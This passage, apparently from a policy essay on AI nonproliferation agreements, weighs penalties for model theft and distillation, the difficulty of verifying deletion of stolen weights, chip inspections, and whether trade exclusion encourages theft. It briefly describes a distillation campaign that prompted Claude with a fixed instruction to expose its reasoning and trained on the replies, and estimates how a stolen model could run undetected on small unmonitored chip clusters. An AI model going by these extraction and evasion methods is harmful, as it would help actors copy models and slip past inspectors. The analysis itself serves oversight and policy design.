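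Members could also penalise the companies involved instead of tracing their products. According to CNAS (2026), the White House promised in April 2026 to hold foreign companies accountable for distilling American models, and a House committee unanimously approved a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Officials can build a case against a company from account records and intelligence, without finding traces in its goods. But if an intelligence agency steals the weights and quietly passes them to a hundred domestic firms, members may not know which firms to penalise.

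### Giving up the copy

An agreement could require a new member to surrender or delete any stolen model, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare their weapons and destroy them under inspection. Inspectors can weigh a tank of mustard gas and watch workers burn it, so they know that particular tank is gone. Deleting a model would be harder to verify, because inspectors who watched an official delete a file would not know whether a copy remained on a drive in another building.

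Chemical inspectors can also miss part of a stockpile if a state hides it. But 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, roughly what Syria declared, needs tanks, buildings and lorries that satellites and defectors may reveal, while a trillion-weight model fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors looking for a stolen model would have no original quantity to compare with what the state hands over, because the thief can easily make any number of copies.

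The state would also have to admit the theft. It might do so if the agreement promised no penalties for past conduct, and the members might prefer an honest declaration to a denial. But the state could accept the amnesty, hand over one copy of the model and keep another.

Checking the chips is more promising than checking the file. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips in declared facilities, at least at first. Inspectors would begin by checking whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Telling an approved model from a stolen one would be harder. Inspectors could perhaps rerun a sample of the work on the approved model and check whether the results match. A hidden copy would then be of little use on any declared chip.

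The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. On the assumptions above, 16 chips could produce 16,000 tokens a second, enough to run 320 copies of the stolen model. Together they have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would fit, though with limited room for its working data. Several groups in different buildings could support a small hacking team. Inspectors could probably prevent a member from running a stolen model across its economy, but they would have trouble preventing it from running a few hundred copies in secret. A lower threshold would help, but it would require inspecting many more universities and companies.

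### Whether exclusion encourages theft

Critics of a trade ban can argue that it would cause the thefts it is supposed to make unprofitable. A state that can rent the best model has less reason to steal it. If members will not sell a state either access to their models or the chips to train its own, stealing may be its only way to get a frontier model.

Suppose unrestricted use of the best model is worth 10 to an outsider, and the best open-weight model is worth 6. Stealing the best model would gain the outsider 4. If it would lose 3 through the effort and likely reprisals, it steals. Now suppose it could join an agreement on easy terms, and that lawful use of the best model, with some restrictions, is worth 8. Stealing would then add only 2, less than the 3 it would lose, so it does better to join.

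The reply to the critics depends on states believing the offer of lawful access. A state that fears being cut off later might value that access at only 6.5. It would then gain 3.5 by stealing the model, which is again more than the cost. China's reluctance to let in American chips suggests that a government can value independence highly. A state that wants the model for secret military work might value unrestricted use at 15, and it would steal the model with or without the offer.

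The distillation campaigns give both sides some support. The Chinese companies were barred from using Claude and went to great lengths to use it anyway, which fits the claim that exclusion encourages copying. But they wanted to build competing models, and lawful access wouldn't have satisfied them if its terms forbade that. Access was also what made the copying possible. According to Anthropic's account in Infobae, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude set out its reasoning before answering, then trained its own models on the responses. A member with lawful access could do the same unless the developer watched for it.

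Google reported seeing many attempts at distillation but no direct attacks by state hackers. It may have failed to detect such attacks, or paying for answers may be easier than breaking in. If paying is easier, shutting out every false account would increase the incentive to steal weights, and developers would need to strengthen the protection of their weights at the same time.

A delay between announcing a ban and starting it could also encourage theft. The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders several years' notice of its export ban, and some used the time to negotiate and join. An outsider facing an AI ban could use a similar delay to stockpile chips and steal a model to run on them. Starting the ban at once would reduce this risk but give governments that sincerely wanted to join less time to do so. Members could instead stop large chip deliveries immediately and delay the restrictions on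 cloud and model access, because they can still cut off that access later.
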